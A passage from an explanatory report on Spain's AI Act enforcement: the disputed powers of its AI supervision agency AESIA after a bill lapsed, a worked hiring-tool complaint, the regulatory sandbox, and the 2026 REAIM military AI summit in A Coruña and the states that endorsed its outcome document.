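On the narrow reading, Spain has not finished designating its authorities. EU market surveillance rules require each country to give its authorities the necessary powers, and the June bill expressly designated AESIA for each of its roles. That would have been largely unnecessary if the 2023 statute had already done it. The deadline was 2 August 2025, so on this reading Spain is well over a year late.

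The broad reading is plausible for requests for information, which a company that wants good relations with its future supervisor will probably answer. It is less plausible for an order to withdraw a product, which the company would have good reason to challenge in court.

The narrow reading is much stronger for fines. Spain's Constitution requires a law to define offences and penalties, and AESIA's statute is only a royal decree. The government wrote in the bill's preamble, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, that only a measure with the rank of a law can define infringements, grade penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. The AI Act also requires each country to set its own rules on penalties. A supporter of immediate fines could argue that the Act is itself binding law and already contains the duties and the maximum fines, but a maximum does not settle who decides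 a case or how serious a breach is. A court would probably annul a fine that AESIA imposed today.

AESIA is not known to have fined anyone under the Act. It is harder to tell whether the agency has opened preliminary inquiries, because Spanish authorities do not normally publish them.

### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose a private company in Valencia uses an AI system to rank job applications, and in December 2026 a rejected applicant complains that the system marks down people over fifty.

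If the bill had passed, AESIA would have handled the complaint itself, because hiring was within its remit. It could have asked the company for information, inspected it, demanded corrections or opened penalty proceedings. But it could not yet have fined the company for breaking the high-risk rules on hiring, because the Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That delay affected this applicant more than the lapse of the bill did.

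The applicant can still write to AESIA today, but other authorities are better placed to act:

- The data protection agency can investigate how the company used the applicant's data and whether a machine took the decision alone, which EU data protection law restricts. It can also impose fines.
- The labour inspectorate can pursue age discrimination in hiring. AESIA's statute leaves the inspectorate's powers intact, and the bill would have done the same.
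- A court can hear a discrimination claim.

Under a 2021 Spanish law, staff representatives can also ask the company for the parameters and rules of any algorithm that affects access to employment.

The answer changes if the tool also infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. Here the lapse of the bill does matter, because AESIA very probably can no longer seek the fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover that the bill would have allowed.

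From 2 December 2027, the company will have to assign trained people to oversee the ranking tool and will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. AESIA can fine the company for breaking these rules only if Spain has passed the necessary law by then and the tool is not exempt as an older, unchanged system. If the tool's developer also made the general-purpose model it is built on, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while Spain would still supervise the company using the tool.

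### Work that needs no fines

The regulatory sandbox is Spain's most practical preparation for the AI Act so far. A royal decree set it up in November 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. In April 2025 the digital ministry chose twelve high-risk systems for it, in fields including employment, biometrics and essential services. The developers worked through the Act's requirements with official advisers, who could see where the rules were unclear or costly to follow.

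The main public result is a set of sixteen compliance guides that AESIA published in December 2025. Two introduce the Act, thirteen explain topics such as risk management, human oversight and data quality, and the last contains checklists. They are useful to a small company without specialist lawyers, especially while the EU's technical standards are late, but they are not binding, and following them does not guarantee that a system complies. They also predate the Omnibus, so readers need to check their dates against the new timetable.

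Twelve projects are too few to show how well the rules work across the economy, and developers who volunteer for a sandbox are probably more careful than average. By August 2027, Spain will also need a sandbox that meets the final Act's requirements. The bill would have made AESIA responsible for it, so that task also now needs a new legal basis, or at least a new decision.

When the Polish and Lithuanian delegations visited in September 2026, AESIA could share its guides and what it had learned from the sandbox, but it had no experience of penalty cases under the Act.

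## The 2026 summit on military AI

On 4 and 5 February 2026, A Coruña hosted the third international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), although AESIA has no power to supervise military AI. The Netherlands began the series in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea continued it in Seoul in 2024. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups attend, and each summit has ended with a document that states can choose to endorse.

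The Hague's Call to Action urged states and others to prioritise the responsible use of military AI. Seoul's Blueprint for Action set out principles, which the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises as compliance with international law, accountability and meaningful human control. Spain wanted the third summit to turn these principles into practical measures.

### Who organised it and who paid

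Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit with the Netherlands and South Korea. The city council's role is less clear, because two statements from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describe it differently. *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (December 2025) presented the council as one of the event's three leaders. *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), published on the closing day, listed it only as a collaborator.

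The second description fits better with the agreement that the ministry and the council signed two weeks before the summit. The agreement appears in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026). The ministries handled the content, the programme and the invitations. The council hired the conference centre, PALEXCO, arranged catering, interpreters and official cars, and helped with accommodation, traffic and security.

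The state provided the money. The cabinet authorised up to €3 million in December, according to the Spanish Ministry of Finance's *Autorizados compromisos de gasto para permitir al Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores* (2025), and the agreement lowered the maximum to €2 million. The money was to cover the conference centre and an official meal for up to a hundred guests. The council had to account for its spending and return anything left over. The government called the arrangement co-financing, but the agreement sets no cash contribution from the council.

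### Speakers and sessions

Bad weather disrupted the plans for both days. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, missed the opening, and a general read a speech by the secretary of state for defence, who was also delayed. The foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, was due to close the summit but never arrived, so Alberto Ucelay, a senior official from his ministry, took over. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, puts attendance at over 1,000. The foreign ministry counted more than 1,500 registrations.

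The main sessions dealt with human control of very advanced AI, military applications, and ethics, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' programme, *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026). Smaller sessions covered autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, cyber operations, logistics, military training and the law of armed conflict. Companies demonstrated their products in an exhibition. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and its human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI (UNIDIR, 2026).

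Two speakers probably disagreed less than they seemed to about keeping a "human in the loop". Teodoro López Calderón, the head of Spain's armed forces, called it a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement", meaning that people must remain accountable for what an AI system does. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, called it outdated, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. He was rejecting a stricter rule, that a person must trigger every weapon, which he said no longer held even for conventional systems. He too wanted clear responsibility throughout the chain of command.

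### What the states endorsed

The summit's outcome document, *REAIM Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), has 28 paragraphs. The last 21 are recommendations to governments, companies, universities and other organisations.

The wording is firmest on human responsibility. States and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility for what military AI does. Systems that help commanders make decisions should support human judgement, not replace it. People who operate military AI and their superiors should receive training that covers the systems' limits and includes a period of practice before operational use.

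Other recommendations are softer. The endorsing states "encourage" clear chains of command and control, so that an individual is responsible for each operation involving AI. They ask governments to "consider" assessing a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deploying it, and to update the assessment as the system or the threats change. They also recommend legal reviews of new weapons, audit trails, and voluntary information sharing between countries, but only where national security allows.

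The document is not binding. It has no clause on its legal status, but it introduces its recommendations with the words "we invite", which create no obligation. It also sets no deadlines and provides for no outside checks.

The text also omits the phrase "human control", although the Spanish government had insisted on preserving such control, especially over the use of force. For decision-support systems, the document recommends a degree of human involvement "appropriate" to the circumstances, such as the task, the risks and the operators' fatigue. The drafters may have chosen that wording because López Calderón and van der Vlugt could both have accepted it.

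The document also doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government set up in 2023, had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that the document omits this and two more of the commission's five core recommendations, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The Seoul document had at least called for safeguards against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*.

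### How many states endorsed it

Thirty-five states endorsed the document on the closing day, as Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later. RSIS counted 40 states three weeks after the summit, and by July the official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*, had 45 names.

Waldersee reports that 85 countries attended the summit, while Ermert reports 80. The Spanish government's count of more than 80 delegations includes international organisations, so the number of countries was probably somewhat lower than 85. Whether 80 or 85 attended, roughly two in five endorsed the document on the day.

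| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 50 to 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | no | no |

Even with the ten late endorsements, the total of 45 states is lower than Seoul's. Of the 45, 22 are EU members and 14 are outside Europe, including Japan, Kenya and Pakistan. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list. Of the five countries whose defence ministers met Robles in A Coruña, only Kenya is on it.

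### Why the United States and China stayed out

Waldersee's report quotes neither government on its reasons. Delegates and other attendees told her that some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and Europe and uncertainty about where that relationship was heading. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits on military AI but fear that their adversaries will ignore those limits. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before.

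The nearest thing to an American explanation for the decision in A Coruña is an argument the United States made at the UN. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, it voted against a resolution on military AI there in October 2025, arguing that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. That argument only partly explains the decision, because REAIM is not a UN process and the United States had endorsed both earlier documents. But the United States had also suspended work on its own international declaration on military AI, so it seems to have been withdrawing from such commitments in general.

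China, by contrast, voted for the UN resolution and supports new UN talks on military AI, so it does not object to discussing the subject with other countries. It may prefer a forum open to every state, since REAIM did not invite Russia. Just Security also expects China to be wary of anything that would limit its current military advantages. Both explanations fit China's refusal to endorse the Seoul document in 2024, but neither explains why it endorsed the document from the first summit.

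### A practical step or a process losing support

The falling number of endorsements is the most obvious sign of decline. RSIS uses endorsement to measure states' willingness to limit military AI. Endorsing the document requires little of a state, so a refusal is fairly strong evidence of reluctance. Horowitz and Kahn add in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

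Horowitz and Kahn still think the process is worth continuing. They argue that medium-sized powers, which started it, could use it to share good practice and train other countries' officials without waiting for the United States or China. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, likewise describes the process as a pragmatic alternative to treaty talks. The endorsing states give this view some support, since they include Ukraine, which is using AI in a war, and the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan.

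The Netherlands and South Korea, which held the first two REAIM summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. One of these resolutions led to a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges. They settled on none of these, though they largely agreed to continue the discussions.

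The Geneva meeting offers evidence for both views. The United States did not attend. Russia opposed binding measures and called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a small group of countries to impose its solutions on the rest. But most states wanted a permanent UN process, according to Just Security. Kenya also announced a fourth REAIM summit, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027, although RSIS had doubted in February that there would be another.

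On 30 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the subject, according to Nguyen (2026) in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

The A Coruña summit deserves only limited credit for this, since the UN had decided in December 2025, two months earlier, to hold the Geneva meeting. The 171 votes for a dialogue are also not comparable with the 45 endorsements of a list of practices, because a government can vote to talk without accepting anything about how its army uses AI. Still, REAIM seems to be losing support as a source of joint declarations, while the UN process involves more governments and requires less of them.

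The larger audience may not produce rules any faster. Separate UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons have run in Geneva for years, and any participating state can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they ended with a weakened agreement to continue for two more years, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What AESIA had to do with it

The AI Act does not cover systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. AESIA therefore could not supervise an army's targeting software even if the next parliament gave it full powers over civilian AI. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply if a rescue service adopted image-recognition software designed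 for army drones.

AESIA had an official part in the summit. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS* page states that the digital ministry supported the event through the agency, but does not explain how. The agreement with the council gives tasks to the digital ministry but none to AESIA. The programme names neither the agency nor its director, Alberto Gago. It lists most speakers without their employers, so someone from AESIA may have taken part, but the agency had no session under its own name. The defence ministry had one on its AI projects and another on Spain's plans to build up its capabilities.

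AESIA's presence was one reason for choosing A Coruña. The agreement begins with the council's offer to organise the summit, then mentions that the city is home to the agency. The foreign ministry's page lists the agency first, followed by the city's facilities and its experience with international meetings. According to the agreement, the council was interested in the economic impact and the publicity.

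The council's offer was probably decisive, since the ministry needed a local partner to run the venue. Several Spanish cities could have made a similar offer, but only A Coruña had a national AI agency. The 2022 decision to put AESIA there therefore plausibly brought the summit to the city, even though military AI lay outside the agency's remit. The summit's value to the city is harder to judge, because the agreement promises an "important economic impact" without estimating it.
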